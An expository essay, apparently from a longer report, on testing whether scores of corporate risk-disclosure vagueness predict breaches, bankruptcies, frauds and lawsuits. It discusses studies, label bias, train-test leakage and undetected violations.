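Wang, Rees and Kannan ran an early test in *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk* (2009). They searched four newspapers and two technology news sites for security breaches at listed companies between 1997 and 2008, and found 62 breached firms. They collected any security risks described in each firm's last annual report before the breach. For comparison, they picked 62 firms with no reported breach and one report from each, chosen at random. Some firms described no security risks, so the 124 firms yielded only 77 descriptions, 43 of them from breached firms.

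Software grouped the descriptions by vocabulary, and a decision tree then used the groups to predict whether a breach had followed. The predictions were right about 77 percent of the time, a figure that Wang, Kannan and Ulmer repeat in the version published in 2013. Predicting a breach every time would have been right for 56 percent of the descriptions.

Even that gap probably overstates how well the method works. Wang and colleagues tried different numbers of groups and kept the number that gave the fewest errors. They call the 77 percent a validation result, but the table behind it covers 62 descriptions, the number they used to build the tree, not the 15 they held back. When they enlarged the sample to 300 firms, accuracy rose to 79 percent, but 238 of those firms had no breach, so predicting "no breach" every time would also have been right for 79 percent of firms.

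Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Cybersecurity Risk*, with 5,534 US-listed firms and 35,308 annual observations from 2007 to 2018. They assumed that firms facing similar dangers describe them in similar words. Their program extracts the sentences about cyber risk from a firm's risk section, and the firm's score is the average cosine similarity between those sentences and what recently attacked firms had written.

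They took the attacks from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that lists data breaches, and kept those in which outsiders accessed personal data by hacking or using malicious software. That left 175 attacks, 69 of which had drawn major news coverage. They used only those 69 to build the score.

A logistic regression then related attacks in one year to scores from the year before. The controls included size, age, profitability, research spending, trade secrets, the length of the risk section, board and ownership characteristics, industry, year, and whether the firm had been attacked before. The coefficient on the score was 0.656 per standard deviation, which multiplies the odds of an attack by $e^{0.656}$, or 1.93. This is a 92.7 percent increase in the odds, which Florackis and colleagues describe as an increase in probability. The two are almost the same for such a rare event.

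There were 175 attacks in about 35,000 firm-years, so the average firm's chance of an attack was roughly 0.5 percent a year. For a firm whose score was one standard deviation higher, the chance was just under 1 percent. Size was a much stronger predictor than the 10-K score. A firm one standard deviation larger had 4.5 times the odds of an attack, as did a firm with an earlier attack on record.

The score is somewhat circular because it is built from the text of attacked firms, and firms repeat their text, so a firm attacked last year will resemble its own earlier text. But the score also predicted attacks without major coverage, which were not used to build it, and with a higher coefficient (0.813). Florackis and colleagues also computed the same kind of score from everything in the risk section except the cyber sentences, and it did not consistently predict attacks, so the result doesn't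 just reflect a general style of writing. These checks make this the strongest evidence in the cyber research that risk text tracks a real danger.

The score partly measures whether a firm mentions cyber risk at all, because firms that don't mention it score zero. In 2011, 49 percent of firms scored zero, and in 2018, 11 percent did.

Other studies report similar results. Using data on 13,000 firms in 85 countries, Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (2023) report in *Cyber Risk* that their score from investor calls, described earlier, also predicts attacks. Turtel and colleagues cite Kesari (2020), who found that US firms' mandatory cyber risk disclosures predict later incidents.

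### Preparation or exposure

When a firm describes a risk in specific terms, it may have prepared for the risk, in which case it should suffer fewer attacks, or it may be exposed to the risk, in which case it should suffer more.

Amazon's annual report for 2000, which Wang and colleagues reprint, contains an example of exposure: "We do not have backup systems or a formal disaster recovery plan". A program that counts particulars could easily give the same score to a company that described its backup systems in just as much detail.

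The results of Wang and colleagues suggest preparation. Descriptions with verbs such as "prevent" and "implement" were associated with no later breach, while those made up of nouns such as "disaster", "loss" and "interruption" were associated with breaches. The results of Florackis and colleagues seem to fit exposure better. Firms with high scores wrote more sentences about cyber risk (a correlation of 0.57), used slightly more words from a standard list of precise terms (0.08), and were attacked more often.

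The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The lowest-scoring sample text that Florackis and colleagues print is from Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, which wrote that it and its suppliers used what they believed were "adequate security measures". The highest-scoring is from Walgreens Boots Alliance, which wrote that it had already experienced threats to its data and systems. So in both studies, firms that stressed their defenses tended to be attacked less than firms that stressed the danger.

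That is a problem for a vagueness score. "Adequate security measures" is very vague, and it came from one of the firms least at risk. A timber company may write vaguely about hackers because hackers aren't much of a threat to it. A researcher who tested vagueness against cyberattacks might find that vague firms suffer fewer attacks, and the finding would have little to do with candor. It would be better to sort the statements into defenses, weaknesses and past incidents, and score each kind separately.

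Even then, a firm may describe a defense it doesn't have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some firms might disclose a lot and invest little, while others might invest heavily without disclosing it.

They also compared each breach with the specific security risks the firm had disclosed. Across 88 breaches, the share price reaction was about 5 percentage points worse when the firm had warned of the kind of breach it suffered. This is surprising, since investors had been told of the risk. Perhaps the firms that gave accurate warnings had the most to lose.

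Studies of share-price crashes also disagree on the direction of the relationship. Richter (2023), in *Early disclosure of risks can reduce decline in stocks*, describes a study of nearly 35,000 firm-years in which disclosing risks was associated with fewer large falls. But *IT Risk Factor Disclosure and Stock Price Crashes* reports that firms disclosing more technology risk had a higher risk of a later crash. Both could be right, because a firm that discloses bad news early may spare its investors a shock, while the firms that write about a particular hazard are mostly those that face it.

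A disclosure can also affect whether the risk comes true. Kim (2025), in *Corporate Transparency and Cybersecurity Risks*, studies a California privacy law that requires companies to disclose what personal data they collect. Criminals can learn from these disclosures which companies have data worth stealing. If criminals choose targets this way, specific disclosures would predict attacks because they help cause them.

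### A shock that no firm caused

The COVID-19 pandemic was useful to researchers because it hit every firm at about the same time, and no firm had caused it or could hide it. Keno Theile, Kai Hoberg and Alexander Himme of KLU, a German university, went through more than 3,400 annual reports filed in 2019, according to the university's summary, *COVID-19 Paper*. Only 19 percent of the US firms had warned of an epidemic or pandemic.

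The event happened to every firm, so its occurrence can't distinguish the firms that had warned of it from those that hadn't. The researchers instead measured how strongly each firm's shares reacted between January and June 2020. Shares of the firms that had warned were more volatile. They fell more when the US government announced its ban on travel from Europe in mid-March and gained more when it announced a $2 trillion stimulus package.

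This suggests that the warnings reflected firms' exposure to a pandemic, since a firm that a pandemic could ruin also has the most to gain from a rescue. They may partly have reflected the industry, because an airline has more reason to mention epidemics than a software company. Investors may also have reread the old warnings in 2020 and sold the shares of firms that had given them. Theile said that the cause could be explained only once each firm had reported its actual losses.

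The 19 percent depends on what counts as a warning. A firm that mentioned only "catastrophic events" would have warned of a pandemic under a loose definition but not under a strict one.

### Six thousand questions and the Brier score

The cyber and pandemic studies each follow one kind of risk, while Turtel and colleagues cover all kinds by having a language model write the questions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the risk sections of 2,820 SEC filings from 2024, and it wrote 6,109 questions, each with a deadline, about 1,953 firms. The same model then searched each firm's later filings and marked whether the event in each question had happened. No person edited or filtered the questions. About a third of the events happened.

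Turtel and colleagues trained a smaller model on the first 5,609 questions and tested it on the last 500. For each question, the model received a summary of the firm's risk section and produced a probability.

They graded the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and $N$ is the number of events. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.01, so the score is their average, 0.087. A forecaster who knew only that a third of such events happen, and gave each one a probability of one third, would score 0.222.

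That is almost exactly the benchmark in the study. In the training questions 32.9 percent of the events came true, and in the test questions 33.8 percent did. Guessing 0.329 every time therefore scores

$$0.338 \times (1-0.329)^2 + 0.662 \times 0.329^2 = 0.2238$$

The other forecasters had these scores on the 500 test questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
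| Trained model | 0.1979 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5, untrained for this task | 0.1986 | 11.3% |
| Guessing the base rate | 0.2238 | 0% |
| The smaller model before training | 0.2381 | −6.4% |

The trained model was well calibrated, meaning that events it called 30 percent likely happened about 30 percent of the time. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the percentage improvement roughly equals the gap between its average forecast for events that happened and its average forecast for those that didn't. The model's gap was therefore only about 12 percentage points. It was better calibrated than GPT-5, but its lead in the Brier score is too small to be meaningful on 500 questions.

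The model did best on legal and regulatory events (0.109) and on disruptions to operations (0.136). Turtel and colleagues think it is easier to settle whether such events happened because they are discrete and firms disclose them explicitly. The scores may also be low because the events are rare. If only 10 percent of the legal events happened, someone who answered 10 percent every time would score 0.09. On questions about revenue and sales the model scored 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

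It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the risk sections, because every model received the summary along with the question, and a question alone can suggest its answer. For example, anyone asked whether a company's costs will rise would guess that they will. Some of the questions aren't about risks, such as whether Ceva, a chip-technology company, will announce a new plan to buy back shares.

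### When the firm supplies the label

All of these answers come from the firms' own later filings, so a risk that came true but that the firm didn't report is labeled as not having happened. Turtel and colleagues accept this, and describe their model as predicting whether a firm will *disclose* that a risk has materialized.

This is a serious flaw when testing a vagueness score, because the same people write the warning and the later report. Suppose two firms each suffer four of the ten risks they named. One reports all four, while the other is as vague as it was in its warning and clearly reports only one. The labels would show 40 percent of risks coming true at the candid firm and 10 percent at the vague one, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that vaguer firms suffer fewer of the risks they name. The labels would be least distorted for questions about revenue or profit, which audited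 accounts can settle, but the model also did worst on those questions.

The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose compromised product spread the breach to its customers, shows how incomplete such reporting can be. Florackis and colleagues wanted to test whether the affected firms had higher scores. They checked the reports of major events that companies filed with the SEC afterwards, but found no affected customer that had disclosed the breach. So they had to treat 38 known SolarWinds customers as the victims, without knowing whether the attackers had got into each one. These customers had higher scores than other firms, averaging 0.49 against 0.44.

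A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 gives companies less freedom to stay silent about cyber incidents. It took effect for most public companies on December 18, 2023 and for smaller ones on June 15, 2024, according to Purdue Global Law School's *SEC Rules on Cybersecurity Incidents*. The number of reported incidents rose, but fewer than 10 percent of the reports dealt with the incident's material impact, according to a law firm's analysis covered in CyberScoop's *Study finds 'significant uptick' in cybersecurity disclosures to SEC*. A label based on these reports would show that an attack took place but rarely how much harm it did.

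The dates may be unreliable too. Many states require firms to announce a data breach within a set time. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes research into whether firms misstate the day they discovered a breach in order to delay the announcement. A delay of a few months can move an attack into the wrong year of a study.

### Bankruptcy as an outside label

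*Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies bankruptcy, an outcome that a firm can't keep out of the court records. Its bankruptcy data come from the Florida–UCLA–LoPucki Bankruptcy Research Database, which academics maintain. The sample has 40,475 annual reports for 2010 to 2021, and in 128 cases (0.32 percent) the company filed for bankruptcy within a year of the report.

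They scored each report with a dictionary of phrases about financial distress, in five groups such as cash shortages and trouble with lenders. A severe phrase, such as doubt that the firm can stay in business, adds 4 points to its group. A moderate phrase adds 2, a mild one adds 1, and a reassuring one subtracts 1.5. Each phrase counts at most three times per report, which limits the effect of boilerplate. Statements that the firm has filed for bankruptcy don't count. A formula converts each group's points to a scale from 0 to 100, with each extra point adding less than the one before. The report's score is the average of the five groups.

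Zhang and colleagues then compared a model that used five accounting measures with one that also used the distress score, testing both on the roughly one-fifth of the data they had held back. Adding the distress score raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.902, while adding a standard count of negative and uncertain words instead raised it only to 0.860. When they ranked the reports by predicted risk, the top tenth contained 15 of the 34 bankruptcies if the model used only the accounting measures and 22 if it also used the distress score.

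The gain therefore comes from seven companies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in AUC runs from 0.035 to 0.111, so the text almost certainly helped in this sample, but it is uncertain by how much. Models trained on earlier years and tested on later ones showed a similar gain, from 0.842 to 0.888. Even with the text score, about 97 percent of the roughly 765 reports in the top tenth were false alarms.

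The accounting model may have been a weak baseline. In the summary statistics, the ratio of debt to assets is 0.250 at the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, so at least half the observations have practically the same value. That value looks like a stand-in for missing data. If so, the accounting model lacked real debt figures for many firms, and some of the text's advantage may have come from information that a complete set of accounts would already contain.

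The study is still better evidence than one that takes its labels from the firm's own filings, because a bankruptcy can be observed however vaguely the firm wrote. But the score it validates counts admissions of trouble, so a company that openly writes that it may run out of money scores high, and one that conceals the same problem scores low. To validate a vagueness score on these data, a researcher would have to compare companies with equally bad accounts and see whether the vaguer ones failed more often.

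### Risks too vague to check

Some disclosed risks are too vague to check against later events. In its 10-K for 2012, Sanderson Farms, a poultry producer, wrote that "Disruptions could be caused by a variety of factors", among them weather, power outages and cyberattacks. A ten-minute power cut would make that warning true. If a researcher counts such minor events, nearly every company's warning comes true every year, and the companies with the vaguest warnings look like the best forecasters. If the researcher counts only serious disruptions, someone has to decide how serious, because the filing gives no threshold.

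Turtel and colleagues told their model to write concrete, falsifiable questions and let it use risks that the text only implied. When a passage is vague, a model can skip it or supply the missing event and threshold itself. If it supplies them, the answer partly tests what the model added. The study has about two questions per filing, but a risk section usually describes many more risks, so most of the text was never tested.

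Leaving out the unscorable statements removes the vaguest text from a test of what vagueness predicts. The remaining statements are all fairly specific, and they differ so little in vagueness that even a good vagueness score may show no relationship with the outcomes. The omission does more damage if firms write most vaguely about the risks that worry them most, because then the missing statements are the ones most likely to have come true.

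A researcher can at least calculate how much leaving out the uncheckable risks could change the rate. Suppose a firm names 20 risks, of which 8 are specific enough to check, and 2 of those 8 come true. The reported rate is 25 percent. If none of the other 12 came true, the real rate is 2 in 20, or 10 percent, and if all of them did, it is 14 in 20, or 70 percent. If all 20 risks were specific enough to check, the researcher would know the exact rate.

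The share of statements that nobody can check, here 12 out of 20, is a reasonable vagueness score. Like any score, it needs testing, and since the statements it counts can't be checked, the outcomes have to come from another source, such as court records or a list of breaches that outsiders keep.

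## Restatements, enforcement actions and lawsuits as the test

When a company's accounts turn out to be wrong, there is often a public record, such as a correction, an SEC case or a lawsuit. Researchers use these records as outcome labels to test scores computed from the company's earlier text. A company can leave an awkward fact out of its next annual report more easily than it can avoid one of these records. But each record exists only because somebody found the problem and acted on it, and vague writing may make both less likely.

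### How a case reaches each list

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. It begins when someone, such as an auditor, a new finance chief or an SEC staff member, finds an error. If management considers the error serious enough, the company tells investors to stop relying on the old figures and publishes corrected ones. The data firm Audit Analytics collects these announcements from 2001 onward. Many restatements correct honest mistakes, so researchers who study deception keep only those that look intentional, for example because the company mentions fraud or an SEC investigation.

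The SEC publishes an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release when it takes action over a company's accounts or their audit. Its staff must first learn of the problem, then investigate it and decide the case is worth bringing. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, quotes an estimate that the release comes out an average of five years after the fraud.

A securities class action is a lawsuit that some shareholders bring on behalf of everyone who bought the company's shares during a stated period, alleging that the company misled them. Lawyers usually file one after the share price falls sharply, and they search the company's past statements for any that the bad news contradicts. A judge can dismiss the case before either side has gathered evidence. A filing is therefore only an allegation, and researchers have to decide whether to count every filing or only the cases that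 survive a motion to dismiss.

Brown, Crowley and Elliott (2020), in *What Are You Saying?*, show how much the choice of list matters. They labeled 10-Ks from 1994 to 2012 for misreporting in three ways. Enforcement releases identified 505 of 37,806 reports (1.34 percent), and restatements that looked intentional identified 527 of 32,098 (1.64 percent). A search of amended 10-Ks for words such as "fraud" and for mentions of investigations identified 697 of 42,314 (1.65 percent). In the years when both sources existed, only 35 percent of the reports identified by that search matched any restatement in the Audit Analytics database.

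The lists also move in different directions over time. Between 2000 and 2010, the share of 10-Ks covered by an enforcement release fell from 2.5 to 0.4 percent, and the share with a suspicious restatement fell from 1.8 to 1.0 percent, while the share with a suspicious amendment rose from 1.0 to 2.0 percent. Companies may have kept better accounts after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules, but the SEC may also have pursued fewer cases after the financial crisis, and its investigations of the later years may not have finished. These counts therefore don't show how much the companies' conduct changed.

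Like earlier researchers, Brown and colleagues left out enforcement actions over bribery and over violations that concerned only disclosure. Those exclusions make sense in a study of false accounts, but they remove the cases closest to what a vagueness score is supposed to measure.

Karpoff and colleagues (2017), in *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research*, compared the standard databases with detailed histories of 1,243 enforcement cases and found that a test's result can depend on which database the researcher uses. According to Brown and colleagues, that comparison favored enforcement releases as a record of serious misconduct, but every database could miss some of the events in a case. Even a fraud as well known as Enron is hard to classify. Brown and colleagues count it among the enforcement cases and cite two releases, while Gow maintains that the SEC never directed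 a release at Enron itself.

### What text adds to fraud prediction

Brown and colleagues tested whether the topics a company writes about help to detect misreporting. Their program groups words that tend to occur together into 31 topics, such as rising income or credit agreements, and measures how much of each 10-K is about each topic. They fit a logistic regression to five years of reports to estimate which topics are associated with misreporting, then used it to score the following year's reports.

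The researchers checked the topics by giving 180 online workers sets of four words, three from one topic and one intruder from another. The workers found the intruder 40 percent of the time, which is better than the 25 percent expected from guessing but low enough to suggest that many of the topics would not mean much to a reader.

The table compares the AUCs of models that used different information. The accounting variables include some stock-market measures. The style variables mostly measure length, readability, tone and sentence structure, so they are the closest to the disclosure-quality scores discussed so far.

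| Information used | Enforcement releases | Restatements | Amended 10-Ks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting variables | 0.708 | 0.597 | 0.589 |
| Style | 0.649 | 0.581 | 0.663 |
| Topics | 0.680 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Accounting and style | 0.719 | 0.606 | 0.667 |
| All three | 0.752 | 0.635 | 0.670 |

Text alone does somewhat better than guessing on every list. Adding topics to the other two raises the AUC by about 0.03 for enforcement releases and restatements, and by a statistically insignificant 0.004 for amended 10-Ks.

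Brown and colleagues also report that topics improved detection by 59 percent among the 5 percent of reports with the highest predicted risk. With topics, that group contained on average 22.4 percent of each year's misreported 10-Ks, compared with 14.1 percent without them. The improvement is smaller when the years are added together, from 70 misreported reports to 96, or 37 percent, because the average counts a year with ten cases as heavily as a year with sixty. The top 5 percent contained roughly 1,490 reports in all, so even with topics about 94 percent of them were false positives.

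These results don't show that misreporting companies write badly, because the findings vary with the list used to identify misreporting. Reports that companies later restated were easier to read than other reports, averaging 18.0 against 18.3 on the Fog index, where a higher number means harder text. For amended 10-Ks the difference went the other way, at 18.4 against 17.9. Both differences are statistically significant, but there was no significant difference for enforcement releases.

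The topics are no steadier, since discussion of rising income predicted enforcement in most years but the direction of the relationship changed from year to year. In Enron's 1999 filing, the share of text on rising income was higher than in 98 percent of comparable filings, which helped to raise its risk score. In the 2000 filing, the share was near the very bottom, and that also raised the score. Brown and colleagues suggest that Enron's executives may have been drawing attention away from the inflated earnings. That may be right, but when the relationship can change direction, one can explain almost any result from a single company afterward.

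Hoberg and Lewis (2017), as summarized by Brown and colleagues, provide better evidence on specificity. They found that companies under SEC enforcement gave fewer quantitative details about their results than their industry peers did, but wrote more about how well they were doing, as we would expect if deceptive companies avoid figures that someone could check.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting fraud detection through textual risk disclosures in annual reports*, tested a disclosure-quality score more directly. They rated the risk disclosures in 41,343 reports against the SEC's guidelines and found that the ratings made fraud detection more accurate. But as with share returns, this doesn't show that the ratings measure quality, because they would improve detection just as much if fraudulent companies wrote better risk sections than honest ones.

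*AuditFraudBench* (2026) gives language models company filings, restated accounts and material from enforcement releases, and asks them to detect misleading passages and identify the type of misconduct. The models struggled to combine the figures with the managers' explanations, and larger models did not consistently outperform smaller ones. Most were open models with no more than 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

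### The same fraud in the training and test data

Frauds often last several years. If the first years of a fraud are in a model's training data and the last years are in its test data, the model can score well by recognizing the company. The risk is greater with text because companies repeat much of it from one year to the next.

Brown and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing companies from the test if they had already misreported in the training years. This reduced the number of misreported 10-Ks in the enforcement test from 419 to 134. In the top 5 percent of predicted risk, the full model now found 24, while the model without topics found 26. In the top 10 percent, the full model found 44 and the model without topics found 40. They still conclude that topics are valuable, partly because adding them to a model that used only accounting variables improved the average annual detection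 rate by 71 percent at the 5 percent cutoff, but the number of reports found in that comparison rose only from 23 to 26.

They describe the removed reports as separate offenses by repeat offenders, and write that no single case spanned the training and test years. That is hard to reconcile with their own example of Zale, a jewelry chain, whose SEC case concerned its accounting for television advertising between 2004 and 2009. The model put Zale in the riskiest 3 percent in every one of those years except 2004, when it had no earlier year of the misconduct to learn from. The topics that contributed most were media and digital technology, which matched Zale's discussion of its advertising. So the model may simply have learned to recognize Zale's reports.

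The remaining 134 reports came from 133 companies, as would be expected if most of the removed reports covered later years of the same frauds.

The same problem led to a correction of another well-known study. Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) combined many small decision trees into a model, which they trained on 28 raw accounting numbers and no text, using enforcement releases as the label. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020), reports an AUC of 0.725 for 2003 to 2008, against 0.672 for a logistic regression on 14 financial ratios.

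Their data contained 146,045 firm-years, of which 964 (0.7 percent) belonged to 413 enforcement cases. They knew that long frauds could inflate the results, so they meant to relabel the training years of any fraud that continued into the test year as honest. But Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that 17 of the cases had two identification numbers each. One was Delphi, whose misreporting ran from 2000 to 2004. The data listed the earlier and later years as separate frauds, so the earlier years stayed in the training data as examples of fraud, and the model then detected the later years of the same fraud.

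In the published results, the riskiest 1 percent of companies in each year included 16 real cases. When Walker restored the original numbers, the model found 9, and only 2.5 percent of the companies it flagged were real cases. The rate for the older logistic regression was 2.6 percent.

Bao, Ke and colleagues at first disputed, in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"*, that this changed their conclusions. They later published a correction that attributed the problem to a coding error. Gow reports that the corrected model found 10 cases, against 8 for the older one. Walker objects that the code worked properly and that the fault lay in how the team had numbered the cases. The journal closed its own investigation after reviewers said that nobody had definitively established misconduct. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct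 Investigation*, criticizes this outcome for not explaining how the error came about.

The correction barely changed the AUC, from 0.725 to 0.723. Losing a few cases from the very top of the ranking hardly changes an AUC, but a regulator with a small staff would look only at the top. A study of rare violations should therefore report how many cases can be found with a score at a cutoff that is practical to use.

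Timing is also a problem, and better identification numbers can't fix it. Bao and colleagues left a two-year gap between training and test data because frauds typically take about that long to come to light. But they labeled frauds using the SEC's releases, which usually take longer to appear. The SEC didn't publish its release on Delphi until 2006, so nobody trying to predict misreporting in 2003 could have used it as a training example. For a fair test, researchers should train only on cases that were public at the time of the prediction, and put all of a company's years in either the training data or the test data, not both.

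### Commercial governance ratings

Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010), in *Rating the Ratings*, tested several commercial governance ratings, which investors have long bought to judge how well companies are run. The raters scored or graded companies on features such as board makeup, executive pay and takeover defenses. Daines and colleagues checked whether the ratings predicted later restatements, shareholder lawsuits and financial performance.

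The ratings mostly didn't predict later outcomes. Where a relationship was statistically significant, it was usually too small to support the rating firms' claims about their products. The exception was a rating based heavily on accounting data, which had some predictive power. The ratings also agreed poorly with one another, so they can't all have been measuring the same quality well.

These ratings are a useful comparison, even though they didn't score vagueness, because the raters had money, staff and customers, and their checklists sounded reasonable. A checklist for good disclosure could sound just as reasonable and fail in the same way. Restatements and lawsuits are imperfect labels, so a weak result doesn't prove that a rating measures nothing, but it does mean that the seller hasn't yet shown that the rating works.

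### How courts and the SEC treat boilerplate

Using lawsuits to test a vagueness score assumes that courts are harder on companies that write vaguely. US law appears to support this assumption. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong if it accompanied them with "meaningful" cautionary language. Congress made clear that boilerplate is not enough. Since 2005, most companies have put these warnings in the risk section of the 10-K.

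In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), Cazier, McMullin and Treu studied 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge had ruled on whether the company's warnings were adequate. They matched the lawsuits with 231 10-Ks and measured the length of each risk section, how few specific details it contained (using the same kind of count as Hope and colleagues), and how much of its wording was standard in the industry. They adjusted the first two measures for the length and specificity of the most similar company's risk section.

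Judges were less likely to find fault with risk sections that were longer or less specific. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter in length lowered the chance of an unfavorable ruling by 7.6 percentage points, and the same move toward less specific text lowered it by 13.7 points. The result for specificity came mainly from names of people, places and organizations. Industry-standard wording made no significant difference.

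The judges' opinions suggest why. Judges who rejected a company's warnings most often did so because the company had left out an important risk, and a broad warning leaves out less than a narrow one. Some judges also relied on shortcuts. One, ruling for Motorola, noted that its risk factors were "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another approved a company's warnings because they were almost identical to wording a higher court had already accepted, which gives other companies a reason to copy that wording.

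SEC staff review companies' reports and send comment letters when they see a problem. Of 33,725 firm-years, 1,607 (4.8 percent) led to a letter about risk factors. Companies that used more of their industry's standard wording were slightly less likely to receive one, with a difference of about half a percentage point between the bottom and top quarters. Using wording common to companies in general, regardless of industry, had no effect. One plausible explanation is that SEC staff specialize by industry, so a risk section that resembles others in its industry does not stand out.

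In their letters to companies, SEC staff complain most often about a lack of specificity. In 200 letters that Cazier and colleagues read, the staff asked for an additional risk factor 57 times and for the removal of one only 7 times. But vague text does not seem to make the SEC more likely to scrutinize a company.

All the companies in the court sample had already been sued, so the sample doesn't show whether companies with vague risk sections are sued less often. Cazier and colleagues also acknowledge that risk sections with more boilerplate may be better in ways they did not measure. But a researcher who treated a favorable ruling as a sign of good disclosure would conclude that vague risk sections are good, even though vague text lowers a quality score.

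The threat of lawsuits also affects how companies write. Marwaha (2023), in *Essays on Risk Factor Disclosures*, compared companies in different federal court circuits, using the chance that a panel of three appeal judges would have a majority appointed by Democratic presidents. Earlier research had found that companies are more likely to lose shareholder lawsuits before such panels. Because individual companies do not control who appoints the judges, the comparison isolates the effect of the courts fairly well. Companies facing a higher risk of losing wrote more complex risk sections, especially if they had bad news.

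Complexity poses a similar problem for validation, though it is not the same as vagueness. A court that is friendlier to shareholders can lead to both more defensive writing and more successful lawsuits. The writing would then predict lawsuits even if it were unrelated to the company's conduct. Cazier and colleagues controlled for the court circuit, which removes the part of this effect that is common to companies in the same circuit.

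### The violations that nobody recorded

Every list in this section contains recorded violations only. If nobody records a violation that did not happen, the chance that a company appears on a list is

$$P(\text{recorded}) = P(\text{violation}) \times P(\text{detected} \mid \text{violation})$$

The last term is the detection rate. A vagueness score might be related to either term, and the two relationships can have opposite signs. Here is an invented example with two groups of companies.

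| | Specific companies | Vague companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 100 | 100 |
| Violations | 10 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Recorded violations | 8 | 6 |

The vague companies commit twice as many violations but have fewer on record. A researcher who knew about every violation would calculate an AUC of 0.60 for vagueness. With only recorded violations, the researcher would calculate 0.46, worse than guessing, and might conclude that vague companies are slightly safer.

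An ordinary regression on recorded violations can't separate vagueness's effect on violations from its effect on detection. The log of the recorded rate is the sum of the logs of the violation rate and the detection rate. In the example, vagueness doubles the violation rate, which adds 0.69 (the log of 2), and lowers the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.3, which adds −0.98 (the log of 0.3/0.8). The regression estimates roughly the sum of these two effects, −0.29, and a larger sample only makes that estimate more precise.

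A low detection rate distorts the test much less if the rate is the same for all companies. Suppose that 10 percent of companies commit a violation, that a third of the violations are detected regardless of the company's text, and that a score has a true AUC of 0.80. The undetected violators are counted as clean, but they make up only about 7 percent of the companies in that group, so the measured AUC is still about 0.78. Researchers therefore have to worry most about whether detection depends on the text.

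The figures in that calculation are realistic. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that in normal times only about a third of frauds at large US companies are detected, and that around 10 percent of these companies are committing fraud in any given year.

Detection also appears to be uneven. In Brown and colleagues' data, companies with an enforcement release typically had about 2.2 times the assets of other companies, while those with a suspicious amendment were no larger than the rest. Large companies may misreport more, but the SEC also has more reason to pursue them. This is another reason to control for size when testing a score.

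The label from amended 10-Ks has the same weakness as the labels that Turtel and colleagues took from later filings, because it depends on the company's own wording. A company that called its misconduct an "adjustment" and mentioned no investigation could escape the label. Brown and colleagues checked 20 amendments that their search had passed over and found one irregularity. If there were 10,000 such amendments, that rate would mean 500 missed cases, compared with the 697 they found.

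### Penalties for candor

Companies can also suffer for disclosing a problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate, and to disclose any serious weakness. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) studied companies that had restated their accounts because of such weaknesses. Some had disclosed the weakness before the restatement, and others had wrongly reported that their controls were sound.

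Among companies that had published false accounts, Rice and colleagues found no evidence that those that had also failed to disclose their weaknesses fared worse. The companies that had disclosed them were more likely to be sued by shareholders and to lose their managers and auditors. An earlier admission may help shareholders argue that managers knew the accounts were unreliable. The companies that admitted a weakness may also have already had worse problems, which would explain some of the difference.

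If the admissions themselves attracted the lawsuits, lawsuits are a biased label for testing candor. All the companies in this comparison had misstated their accounts, and the more open ones were more likely to be sued. In that case, testing a vagueness score against lawsuits would favor the companies that had kept quiet. The same bias could affect any record of broken promises that depends on what the organization admits, including records of AI developers breaching their safety frameworks.

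### Estimating what went undetected

Researchers have three main ways to separate violations from detection. Each replaces the assumption that the record is complete with a different assumption.

A *partial-detection model* estimates both parts of the formula at once:

$$P(\text{recorded}_i) = \Phi(x_i\beta)\times\Phi(z_i\gamma)$$

Here $x_i$ contains the factors that affect whether company $i$ commits a violation, and $z_i$ those that affect whether anyone detects it. The function $\Phi$ turns each total into a probability, and this simple version assumes the unobserved influences on the two parts are unrelated. Vagueness is included in both $x_i$ and $z_i$, so the model can estimate its two effects separately. But because the data never show the two parts individually, separating them reliably requires a factor that affects detection without affecting the violation, such as an unexpected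 scandal elsewhere in the industry that makes investigators examine every company more closely. If companies saw the scandal coming and behaved better, the estimates would be wrong. Without a suitable factor, the answer depends mainly on the shape of $\Phi$, which the researcher chose for convenience.

In *random audits*, an investigator chooses companies by lottery and examines them all equally thoroughly, so how a company writes has no effect on whether it is examined. The SEC's reviews don't ensure this. The agency reviews every listed company at least once every three years, but it reviews some more often and does not reveal how it chooses them. Its staff also mostly read what a company has filed, while an audit would need access to internal records.

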